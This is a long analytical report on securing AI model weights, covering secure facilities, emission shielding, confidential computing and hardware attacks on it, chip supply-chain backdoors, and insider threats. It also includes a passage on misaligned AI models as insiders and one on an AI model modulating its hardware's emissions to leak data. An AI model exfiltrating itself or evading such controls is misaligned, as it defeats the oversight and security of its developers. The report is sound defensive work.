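The standard wall has three layers of plasterboard, each five-eighths of an inch thick, on metal or wooden studs with sound insulation between the studs. The reinforced versions add steel mesh or half-inch plywood and are rated at five minutes of resistance to forced entry under the rules for SCIFs abroad. Builders can also construct a vault with eight inches of reinforced concrete or quarter-inch steel plate.

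A SCIF has one main door, with a combination lock and a separate access control device, and every outside door has an alarm. Windows must not open, and those within 18 feet of the ground need alarms and protection against forced entry. A duct opening larger than 96 square inches needs steel bars or a grille, unless the opening is less than six inches across in one direction.

A thin wall can be enough to delay an intruder until guards arrive, but only if the alarm goes off when he starts breaking through it. A motion sensor inside the room detects him only once he is through, and he may then have five minutes with the machines. In that time he could copy about 38 gigabytes over a one-gigabit connection, or 2% of a two-terabyte model, though data centres have much faster links. He could also leave a device behind, so even if guards drive him off, the company should treat every machine he could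 have reached as suspect.

The 15-minute response allowance looks too generous for weights. If the official who approves the SCIF agrees, a fence with a controlled gate can justify the standard wall and the slower response. That is a weak defence against an operation with a thousand people and a billion dollars, though it may be reasonable for an office full of papers.

### Adapting the rules to data centres

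Thiergart and colleagues call the secure space a Red Zone. All equipment on the SL5 network, and every place where staff use it, must be inside one. The weights in a running server are readable and nobody can lock the server in an office safe, so a data centre is in effect open storage. The draft gives a five-minute response time for open storage and does not mention the 15-minute allowance.

In several other respects the draft is stricter than the government's rules:

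- It prohibits windows unless a safety code requires them.
- Every entrance needs a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that lets staff check each person and stops anyone from following an employee in. For SCIFs, a vestibule is only a recommendation.
- At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and everyone without the highest internal clearance needs an escort.
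- Cables that carry traffic from a weight enclave out of the Red Zone must run in hardened or alarmed conduit even if the traffic is encrypted. The government requires this only for unencrypted traffic.

Under the draft, accreditation would be looser for a Red Zone than for a SCIF, because the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would grant it instead of a government official. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

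They also say that companies need only an "applicable subset" of ICD 705, depending on what the companies want to protect. Soundproof walls are very important for protecting research know-how, which staff can reveal in conversation, but do little to protect model weights. AI data centres may need additional rules. For example, they need far more power and cooling than an office, so their walls have more and larger openings. The draft also does not settle how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several Red Zones share.

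Fisher says that a room built to ICD 705 costs several times as much as ordinary office space, and that prices for materials and skilled labour are already inflated. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered all American SCIFs to meet the standard by the end of 2028. An AI company that wants SL5 buildings by 2028 or 2029 would be competing with the defence industry for the same builders, which may raise the cost further.

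### Leaked signals

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves and disturbs the power supply in ways that depend on the data it is processing. Someone with a good receiver nearby can sometimes recover part of that data. TEMPEST is the US government's name for protection against this. In a Red Zone, this protection consists of shielding in the walls, equipment that smooths the power supply, and a ban on wireless devices.

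Thiergart and colleagues also require shielded racks for machines that process protected models in a weight enclave. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, so that only a ten-billionth of the power gets out. Because the power of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance, this has roughly the same effect as moving the listener 100,000 times farther away. The draft does not settle whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

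These signals are probably a bigger threat to keys than to weights. A listener who could recover 1,000 bits per second would have a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second but would need over 250 years for a terabyte of weights. TEMPEST therefore matters most where someone who obtained the key could also get the encrypted file. Thiergart and colleagues add a more speculative reason for the racks, which is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send messages out.

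Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's rules, a government specialist decides case by case whether a SCIF needs radio shielding, based partly on classified information about threats. Fisher overgeneralizes by describing a properly built SCIF as a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio waves), and overstates its protection by calling it immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping. A private company that accredits its own building would probably not see the classified threat information, so the simplest course is to shield everything.

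### How confidential computing works

Guards and shielding do nothing against a hacker who takes over a server through the network. Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights safe even then. It creates a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine can't read. For an AI accelerator (a chip specialised for running models), the process goes roughly like this:

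1. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a unique secret key into the chip. The key and the circuits that guard it are the root of trust, on which all the later steps rely.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (the software built into it) carries the manufacturer's signature. It records a fingerprint of what it loads.
3. The hardware sets aside protected memory. A server's main processor encrypts whatever it writes there. An accelerator usually just blocks access from outside.
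4. The owner of the weights asks for proof of what is running. The chip signs the fingerprints with its secret key, and the owner checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the software is an approved version. This step is attestation.
5. If the check succeeds, the owner sends the key to the weights through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area.
6. The encrypted weights arrive, and the chip decrypts them and runs the model. It encrypts any protected data again before the host machine can see it.

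Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the appeal of secure hardware for people who upload data to remote servers they don't control. If everything works, a cloud company's administrator can start and stop the machine but can't read the weights, and neither can a hacker who has stolen the administrator's password. The owner of the weights also releases the decryption key only after checking the machine, so intruders can't get the key just by setting up their own server.

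Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that an accelerator holds the weights unencrypted in its own high-speed memory. The hardware controls who may read that memory, but an attacker who bypasses those controls can read the weights directly. Jain and colleagues say that encrypting the memory would be prohibitively slow because the chip has to read the weights for every step of the calculation.

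By one estimate, confidential computing currently increases delay for users by about 10–20%, and most models today reportedly run without it. That delay may be hard to accept for a public service in a competitive market, but it seems small for a company's best unreleased model, especially compared with the other demands of SL5.

### Attackers with physical access

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that require physical access to the server. WireTap and Battering RAM captured valuable data from memory, but only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. TEE.fail worked on DDR5, DDR4's successor, and so applied to the latest protections from Intel and AMD.

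The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000. The researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say they used it to extract cryptographic keys from the protected areas of both companies' processors, including in some cases the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. They then used such keys to undermine confidential computing on NVIDIA's accelerators, so that AI programs could run without any of the protections.

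The attestation keys are the most worrying part, because an attacker who has one can sign a false statement that an unprotected machine is protected. If the owner of the weights believes the statement, it sends the decryption key to a machine that the attacker can read. The attacker may not need to enter the owner's building, because he could get an attestation key from a genuine machine that he bought. The owner can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from a list of its own machines in buildings it guards.

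Even an OC1 attacker, RAND's lowest class, could afford the equipment. Such an amateur would still lack the skill and a way into the building, but a technician who works on the servers already has physical access.

AMD confirms in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that the attack compromised encrypted data, but says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are "out of scope" for the product. Intel doesn't plan any either, according to SC Media, a security news site.

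The reply is a fair statement of what AMD had promised. It is also reasonable for a developer that runs its models in its own guarded building, where guards can deal with physical attackers and the chip's protections are needed mainly against remote ones. It is much less satisfactory for a developer that rents servers or lets customers run the model on their own premises, because the people with physical access then work for somebody else, and protection from them was one of the main reasons to use confidential computing.

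The results also mean that the chip's security depends partly on the building's. Confidential computing still helps against a hacker who breaks in over the network, but it may fail once an intruder is inside the building.

### What current accelerators lack

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect model weights even if an attacker controls the host machine, intercepts data travelling between chips or attacks the chip itself. They conclude that current commercial products do not fully meet this requirement.

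One gap is that the accelerator relies on the host's main processor. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted execution environment in that processor to isolate memory and check code, which is why TEE.fail could affect them through Intel's and AMD's chips. The draft requires the accelerator to control its own memory, so that even a host with full privileges can't override the settings.

Such a design seems possible. Thiergart and colleagues mention Ascend-CC, a research architecture from 2024 that doesn't require trusting the main processor. It also checks that tasks run in an approved order, which would help against composition attacks (harmful combinations of permitted operations). Current chips can't prevent these attacks, and the draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time.

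Tamper protection is another gap. The draft calls for it around every part of the chip that holds unencrypted data, including the cores that do the calculations. Protecting only the small area that stores the keys would leave the weights exposed.

According to Jain and colleagues, confidential computing protects the link between the processor and its accelerators and the fast links within one group of accelerators. Such a group can be as large as a full rack in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system. The protection does not cover the ordinary network between racks, and a single machine without confidential computing breaks it for the whole group. A model that runs within one rack is therefore much easier to protect than a training run across hundreds of racks.

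Thiergart and colleagues want companies that buy chips for SL5 to test a sample before accepting delivery, rather than rely on the specification sheet. The tests would check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned code. They can find features that don't work as advertised, but they are less likely to find a flaw that nobody has thought to test for.

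### Sealed hardware for weights

A more ambitious idea is a tamper-proof module that holds the weights and never releases them, as a hardware security module does with cryptographic keys. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations what would do most for AI security. The module ranked eighth in importance, and confidential computing ranked fourth. The ranking suggests that people in the field take the idea seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a module.

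The main difficulty is size, because the module has to contain the chips that run the model. Jain and colleagues used accelerators with 46 gigabytes of memory each, and a two-terabyte model would need 44 of them just to store its weights. Chips with four times the memory would reduce this to 11. The module would still be a large box, with thick power cables and cooling pipes that enter through openings that also need protection. Replacing failed chips would also be hard, because nobody is allowed to open the module.

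A module that holds model weights could erase its copy at the slightest disturbance, because the developer could reload the weights from another copy in encrypted storage. A false alarm would cause some downtime, whereas a hardware security module that erases its keys after a false alarm may destroy something the owner needs. The designer could therefore make the weight module's sensors very sensitive, though not so sensitive that frequent false alarms lead staff to switch them off.

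### Hiding the memory layout

Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a much cheaper software defence that works on existing chips. Programs that run language models normally load the weights in order and store them in long continuous stretches of memory. Someone who obtains a raw copy of that memory can use the pattern to work out which numbers belong where. CloakLM breaks the pattern by loading the layers in random order, scattering the pieces around the memory and moving them again from time to time. It also fills the link to the accelerator with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data through it.

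In their main test, Jain and colleagues used models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In the two models where they measured memory layout, CloakLM reduced the share of memory laid out continuously from over 90% to below 3%. Working from a raw copy for about eight hours, they could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a model without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. Rearranging the memory took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and they found no measurable slowdown when the model ran.

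The attacker in this test tried different orders for the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. This is hopeless when the memory is scattered, because 64 megabytes split into 32 two-megabyte pieces can be ordered in about 10^35 ways. But an attacker who could tell whether two pieces belong next to each other would need at most 992 comparisons. The test therefore shows that CloakLM defeats this method of reassembling the weights, but a better method might succeed. Brown and colleagues similarly found that a thief could easily undo their own rearrangement of weights for a single layer.

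Eight hours is also a short time for a state. Once it has a copy of the memory, it can spend months working out how the data fits together, and rearranging the data in the original memory no longer makes a difference.

Jain and colleagues aim to make theft harder and acknowledge that they can't make it impossible. They assume that the host machine is trustworthy, because anyone who controls it can look up where each piece is. CloakLM thus protects against an attacker who reads the hardware from outside, while confidential computing is strongest against one who has taken over the host. A company could reasonably use both, but an adversary with a hacker on the host and a technician at the rack could find out where the pieces are and read them from the hardware.

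### The supply chain

All these protections assume that the chip is what its manufacturer designed. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. Confidential computing starts with the owner checking a chip by having it sign a statement with its secret key, but an altered chip can sign the same statement as an unaltered one. Updating the firmware doesn't help either, because the altered hardware checks and runs the update.

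The draft recommends checking both suppliers and their goods. A company should keep an inventory of its suppliers, ranked by how critical they are, and assess them continuously. Its contracts should extend the security requirements to subcontractors. It should buy from lists of qualified manufacturers and inspect critical hardware before first use and at intervals afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. The US government has a Trusted Foundry programme for making sensitive chips, but private companies can use it only if they are working on a government contract.

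Inspection is good at finding counterfeits and added components, because the inspector can compare the suspect part with a genuine one. It is much worse at finding a small change inside a chip with billions of transistors. If the attacker changed the design itself, every chip has the same flaw and the inspector has no clean chip to compare against.

If an attacker altered only a few chips, inspecting a sample may miss them. Suppose 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 are bad and the company inspects 200 at random. Even if inspection always recognises a bad chip, the chance of finding at least one is about 18%. To raise that chance to 90%, the company would have to inspect about 2,000 chips, and some kinds of material analysis destroy the part.

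Adding a second supplier can make encrypted links more secure, but it can also increase the risk from compromised accelerators. Two encryption devices in series protect the traffic as long as one of them is sound. Accelerators work in parallel, and each holds readable weights, so a backdoor in either supplier's chips could expose some of them. If each of two suppliers has an independent 10% chance of a backdoor in its chips, the chance that at least one does is 19%. A compromised chip might hold only a fragment of the model, but buying from more suppliers still gives an attacker more factories to target.

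A second source of accelerators also lets a company stop using a supplier it no longer trusts without shutting down. The company can expose sabotage by running the same calculation on both makers' chips and investigating differences too large to be rounding errors. This comparison would not reveal a chip that calculates correctly while leaking data.

In practice there is little choice of supplier. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA has about 92% of the accelerator market, and rival chip designers may use the same factory. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a diverse supply "where feasible" and other safeguards where it isn't.

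A backdoor in the chip defeats the controls that run on that chip, but to say it bypasses everything else goes slightly too far, because the weights still have to leave the building. The hardware that limits outgoing data is separate, and the shielded rack would block most of what the chip could send by radio. A device that only limits data is far simpler than an accelerator, and a company needs very few of them, so it can inspect every one thoroughly and connect two from different makers in series.

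## Controls on insiders

Walls, sealed racks and tested chips do little to stop people whose jobs require access to them. The American government defines insider risk as the threat that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026). Apollo Research explains on a page with the same title that this access can include a special understanding of the organisation that helps someone exploit its weaknesses. Employees keep that understanding after they leave the company and hand in their badges.

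### Kinds of insider

Insiders differ in how they come to cause harm:

- A careless insider means no harm but leaves a copy of the weights on a laptop, or approves a colleague's request without reading it.
- A disgruntled insider has a grudge and may want to hurt the company more than to profit.
- A bribed or coerced insider may have been honest when the company hired him. Someone later offered him money or threatened him.
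- A planted insider applied for the job in order to steal.
- An outsider with a stolen identity has no authorised access, but the company's computers treat him as the employee he is impersonating.

According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, the cybersecurity firm Hacktron AI says three of its researchers used an AI model from Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026. From there, they reached some internal systems. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings.

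Most controls work against only some of these people. A background check may expose a planted candidate but does nothing about a stolen password. Better pay and fair treatment may prevent a grudge but won't deter a trained agent. RAND's scale of attackers puts a lone insider in the same class as a crime syndicate, so it is of little use in deciding which of these controls a company needs.

### Fewer people with access

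Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. To see how much this might help, suppose an adversary has an independent 1% chance each year of recruiting each person with access.

| People with access | Chance of at least one recruit | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 80% |
| 30 | 26% | 4% |

A shorter list of people with access helps far more if a theft takes two people than if one can steal the weights alone. The real benefit is probably smaller than the headcount alone suggests, because a spy agency with only 30 targets can study each of them more closely, and its first recruit can tell it which colleague to approach next.

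If RAND is right that an interface to the model is enough for most uses, most researchers could work without direct access to the weights. Such an interface is the most broadly useful control on insiders because it doesn't depend on knowing who is dishonest. If it never releases the weights file, then a bribed researcher, a careless one, or someone with a stolen password can't copy the weights through it. The remaining risk lies mainly with the people who maintain the interface, since they could change what it releases.

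### Two-person control

Some staff still need to be able to move the weights or change how they are protected. Two-person control prevents any of them from doing so alone. Thiergart and colleagues let each company decide which actions need two people, but emphasize those involving protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with the company's highest internal clearance. The company can enforce two-person control by splitting a key so that neither person's part works without the other's.

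A two-person rule fails if both people are working for the adversary. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating these duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Suppose a company pairs its 30 custodians at random, and 2 of them are spies for the same state. Only one of the 435 possible pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2) consists of both spies, so a random draw has a 0.23% chance of putting them together.

But random pairing protects rare actions much better than daily ones, because the spies need to be paired only once. If the company moves weights 12 times a year and draws a new pair each time, the spies have about a 3% chance of being paired at least once that year. If it draws a new pair every working day, 250 times a year, the chance is about 44%.

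Requiring staff to work in pairs offers no protection if two spies in a staff of 30 can choose their shifts, because they will sign up for the same night. If only one of them can choose, and the company draws his partner at random from the other 29, he has a 1 in 29 chance of getting the other spy each time and can keep volunteering. The company should therefore draw up the roster itself, announce the pairs late and refuse all swaps, even though friendly swaps make shift work easier to bear.

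Two-person control more often fails because the second person approves whatever he is asked to. A tired employee who trusts his colleague adds little security. NIST warns that requiring two people can be dangerous when safety requires an immediate response. A sensible compromise is to require two people to grant access or export weights, but let one person cut off access in an emergency.

### Vetting and the five sensitivity levels

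The draft standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for weight custodians. A separate document from the task force, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework* (2025), sets out the detailed definitions and procedures. The draft gives these main features:

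| Level | Vetting | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form and baseline checks | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and his references | Notice of travel; acceptance of two-person control |
| SenL-5 | Interviews, as for SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

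The disclosure form is modelled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. The company checks the answers only against sources a private firm may lawfully use.

Thiergart and colleagues require the screening to be repeated every 18 months at SenL-1, the lowest level, and every 13 months at SenL-5, the highest. A person whom a spy agency recruits at a random moment would therefore work an average of nine months before the next check at SenL-1, and six and a half at SenL-5. Either is long enough to steal the weights. They also require a new check when monitoring finds something worrying, which probably matters more than the fixed interval.

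The levels are hard to reconcile with the draft's building rules. Everyone below SenL-5 needs a SenL-5 escort in a Red Zone, but researchers' offices on the SL5 network must also be in a Red Zone. Read literally, the draft requires a company either to give hundreds of researchers the clearance meant for weight custodians or to have custodians escort them all day. A later version could fix this by letting people with lower clearance work unescorted in rooms where nobody can access the weights.

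Government vetting is also more thorough for people who could do more damage. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends it for AI companies that must comply with export controls. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of official lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or test them for weapons-related abilities would also face questions about their contacts abroad. The few who could move raw weights would get the closest scrutiny, including a review of their finances, since debt can make a person easier to bribe.

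Vetting is most useful against planted insiders, who may have to invent part of their past, and much less useful against people who change after they join.

### Monitoring and false alarms

Monitoring is meant to catch those people. The draft's measures range from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lower levels to intensive monitoring of how custodians use the most sensitive systems. NIST says personnel records can be especially important, because some insiders are repeatedly disgruntled or in conflict with colleagues before they act. It also warns that using these records raises privacy concerns, and advises involving lawyers.

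Spies are rare, so even a method that catches most of them can flag far more innocent people than spies. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, 3 of whom are spies, and a monitor that flags 90% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 3 spies and 30 innocent people, so a flagged person has about a one in twelve chance of being a spy.

This is still useful, because the chance was one in a thousand before the flag. A security team can quietly look into 33 people but not 3,000. Suspending all 33 would be a serious mistake, and staff would soon start hiding things from the security team.

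False alarms also accumulate over time. If the monitor reassesses staff every month and its errors are independent, it will produce about 360 false alarms a year and flag around 11% of honest staff at least once.

A second test helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If it had the same error rates, the people flagged by both tests would include, on average, 2.4 spies and 0.3 innocent people. In practice, the two tests would often err on the same people. If an engineer works at night because his family lives in Asia, one test might flag him for his hours and the other for his foreign calls.

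The company could also focus its monitoring on the people who can do the most damage. Among 30 custodians, the same monitor would raise a false alarm about once every three rounds, so the security team could investigate each alarm carefully. This is another reason to keep the list of custodians short.

The 90% is the least certain number in this example, because a company can identify false alarms by investigating them but can't count the spies it missed. It could test the monitor by having employees imitate a thief, though a trained spy would probably be more cautious.

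### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express's *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

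On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, the judge threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that the evidence was insufficient to prove that Ding "knew or intended" at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets remained. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

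The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. As far as the reports show, the files did not include model weights. The more than 2,000 pages that prosecutors presented at the trial would be about 6 megabytes as plain text, so a limit on outgoing data low enough to stop the theft of weights would have let them through.

The charges allege that Ding began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. According to the original indictment, as described in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, Google was alerted to some uploads only in December 2023, about 19 months after the first. When an investigator questioned him, Ding allegedly replied that he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. Soon afterwards he booked a one-way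 ticket to Beijing and resigned.

Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there while he was in China promoting his own company. If so, Google might have caught him by comparing his badge records with the locations he logged in from. Most large companies already keep both sets of records, and comparing them doesn't require judging an employee's loyalty.

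Ding had worked at Google for about three years before the first alleged upload, so even a thorough check at hiring would probably have found nothing. He also doesn't fit neatly into any of the usual categories of insider. The evidence in the reports suggests ambition more than a grudge or a bribe, since a Chinese start-up had offered him a senior post and he went on to found his own. Even after an 11-day trial, the jury and the judge disagreed about whether the evidence proved he meant to help a government. Controls that depend on recognising a spy's motives would have had the same difficulty.

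### The recording device at OpenAI

The OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors charged in October 2026 has not been convicted. If he is, he faces up to five years in prison, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*.

Investigators believe that someone installed the device around 28 September, and OpenAI staff found it on 30 September. Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reported that the meeting room had no camera at the time. Cameras elsewhere in the office had allegedly recorded the engineer near the room about half a dozen times that month. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. According to PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026), the new camera allegedly filmed him on 5 October looking behind the television where the device had been. The same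 day, security officers found a similar device in a bag with his identification.

If the allegations are true, OpenAI reacted quickly and well once it had found the device. Catching him earlier would have been harder. According to the complaint, he had spent about a month asking an internal AI tool about meeting rooms and calendars. Employees ask such questions every day, so a monitor that flagged them all would produce far more false alarms than the one in the example above. A question is more suspicious when the employee has no reason to use the room, but to detect that, the monitor needs information about what each employee's job requires.

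A later court filing adds a possible foreign connection. According to NDTV's report on the filing, the engineer looked for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and a member of the Saudi royal family kept in touch with him and wanted to hire him for an AI start-up there. His lawyers did not respond to a request for comment. A job offer is weak evidence of spying in an industry where companies constantly try to hire each other's engineers. When the charges became public, investigators had not established whether anyone else had directed him or received a recording.

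OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. The alleged target was conversation, and RAND argues that know-how is far harder to contain than weights.

Former employees told Reuters that the incident did not surprise them. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, which led to the earlier complaint that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it. Five people familiar with the company's practices also said that it had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

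OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the large repository does not contain model weights. It says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source told Reuters that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

Both accounts could be accurate. The former staff described code and documents that most employees could see, partly in earlier years, while OpenAI's reply concerns its weights and most sensitive projects today. The reply gives some reassurance about the theft of weights but much less about the theft of know-how. Moving a quarter of those engineers also suggests that OpenAI thought a good deal needed fixing.

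### Why organisations miss insiders

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected cases of this kind from nuclear sites, armies and other guarded organisations in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They found that managers tend to assume serious insider problems happen elsewhere, trust background checks too much, and assume that colleagues will report warning signs and follow security rules.

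In Bunn and Sagan's best-known example, two bodyguards of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, acted together to shoot her dead in 1984. A company that relies on two trusted custodians should take seriously the possibility that they might conspire, even though it's easy to dismiss as too unlikely to plan for.

Warning signs can also be split between departments. A manager may know that an engineer is angry, while the travel office knows he has been abroad and the security team knows he copied some files. NIST therefore recommends an insider threat team drawn from several disciplines, and Thiergart and colleagues want it to coordinate the information security, personnel, legal and physical security staff. Such a team might have connected Ding's uploads with his absences sooner. It would also hold a lot of private information about employees, which would make it a good target for a spy.

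Bunn and Sagan's cases are all failures, because successful prevention rarely makes news. The cases show how organisations miss insiders but not how often, so a company can't use them to estimate its own risk.

### AI systems as insiders

An AI system that works inside a company can have the same access as an employee. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, apply the methods of personnel security to such systems. They argue that these systems vary in trustworthiness, as people do, and could cause harm, especially if an outsider subverts them. Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned models as insiders but have not yet added measures designed for them. Some existing controls would carry over, such as limiting what the system can reach and requiring a person to approve its actions, but others would need changes. For example, if two copies of the same model have to approve an action,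 they may share a fault and both approve it.

### What a private employer may ask

The draft's vetting has a serious legal problem in California, where most leading American AI companies have their headquarters. State law requires an employer that orders an investigative report on a candidate from an outside firm to explain the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. These rules are reasonable for most jobs, but Tom Lyons, who works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that they can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counter-intelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it concerns.

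Thiergart and colleagues list two related problems as unsolved. One is whether companies can monitor staff closely enough under California and Illinois law. The other is how to screen foreign citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. Private companies also have no access to intelligence files, so a planted candidate with a well-prepared history could pass every check a company is allowed to make.

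The government could do the check itself and send the company only a recommendation, as Just Security suggests. A June 2026 presidential memorandum already lists help with personnel vetting among the ways agencies may support AI companies. An unofficial copy of a later version of the SL5 Task Force's draft, *Personnel Screening*, describes a formal government partnership as the strongest option and the five sensitivity levels as the alternative for companies without one. Government vetting seems right for the few dozen people who can reach the weights, but extending it to everyone else would give the government a large say in whom private companies may employ.

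### Foreign-born researchers

American AI companies couldn't simply stop hiring foreigners. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and blocked its own foreign employees from accessing them. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later.

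Nationality is also a very poor way to find spies. Suppose 70% of a company's 3,000 staff come from abroad and all 3 spies are among them. Banning foreign staff would remove 2,100 people, or 700 for each spy, while the monitor in the earlier example flags about 12 people for each spy it catches. The ban would do nothing about a citizen who takes a bribe. Ding and the OpenAI engineer are both foreign nationals with permanent residence, but two cases are far too few to show that foreigners are more likely to steal.

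Just Security argues for looking at contacts and conduct instead of nationality, and an existing American rule on arms exports offers a model. Under that rule, nationality alone does not bar an employee from controlled information, and companies may ask about regular travel to certain countries, business ties there and continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens. Someone with parents in Beijing may still face more questions than a colleague from Ohio, so this approach reduces unfairness without removing it. Companies would also lose much less talent than under a ban.

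### Whistleblowers and speed

An employee who gathers documents to expose wrongdoing can look much like a spy. The AZB reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers after an internal investigation into how they had handled sensitive information. The researchers publicly disputed the circumstances of their dismissal and questioned whether staff could still discuss AI safety.

The objection that insider controls deter whistleblowers is a strong argument against monitoring messages and documents, but not against controls on the weights themselves. A whistleblower may need a few pages of evidence, but not two terabytes of weights. A company could therefore guard the weights very strictly while giving staff a protected way to report problems to someone outside their management. This would also serve the company's own interests, because insiders can expose weak security, as they did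 when they warned OpenAI's leaders and board, and staff who fear their own security team would be less likely to speak up.

Tighter security also slows work, which companies want to avoid. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. Companies also use an open research culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas, so limiting the information each employee can see could make it harder to recruit and keep people.

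The burden of protecting the weights seems manageable. In a company of 3,000, the strictest vetting and monitoring could apply mainly to 30 custodians, or 1% of staff, although everyone else would have to use a restricted interface. Protecting know-how would slow far more people, because nearly every researcher has some. A company that can't do both should start with the weights, where it can get much more security for each hour of research lost.

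## Whether defences hold when attack modes are combined

If a company hires hackers to attack its network, burglars to test its buildings and investigators to tempt its staff, passing all three tests shows only that it can resist attackers who work separately. An intelligence agency employs all three kinds of specialist, and each can do part of the job for the others.

### Separate and joint requirements

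A claim that a system resists attack can mean two different things. Both can be defined exactly using the 38 attack vectors on RAND's list and an adversary with a total budget B of money, people and time. For any set S of these vectors, let c(S) be the smallest budget that allows a theft using only vectors in S. If no budget is enough, c(S) is infinite.

- The separate requirement is that c({v}) > B for every single vector v. An adversary who has to stick to one vector can't afford to steal the weights, whichever vector he picks.
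- The joint requirement is that c(V) > B, where V is the whole list. An adversary who can mix vectors however he likes can't afford it either.

A system that meets the joint requirement also meets the separate one, because giving attackers more options never makes the easiest theft harder. But a system that meets the separate requirement may not meet the joint one, because some thefts need more than one vector, and one vector can make another easier. For example, an employee who describes the network to hackers may save them months of work.

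Whether a theft succeeds also depends partly on chance, so in practice c(S) might be the amount an attacker must spend for a 10% chance of success. This changes its values but doesn't affect the argument.

RAND's security levels are meant to stop attackers who can combine whatever methods they have, such as an operation by a thousand people at SL5. But the experts whose scores helped to set the benchmarks rated one attack vector at a time. RAND acknowledges that these scores leave out an attacker's ability "to creatively string these attack vectors together", which influenced the levels only indirectly, through the experts' advice. RAND did not calculate whether the measures against each vector would together protect against all of them at once. The nuclear design basis threat goes further in one respect, because it assumes that the armed attackers have an accomplice on the staff.

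### A tree of attacks

In an attack tree, the adversary's goal is at the top and the ways to reach it branch out below. Under an OR branch any one option is enough, so the cheapest sets the price. Under an AND branch the adversary needs every step, so he pays for all of them. This small tree uses invented prices:

- Steal a usable copy of the weights (AND)
  - Get a readable copy (OR)
    - Hack a server that is running the model: $4 million
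    - Recruit an employee to export the file: impossible, because two people must approve every export
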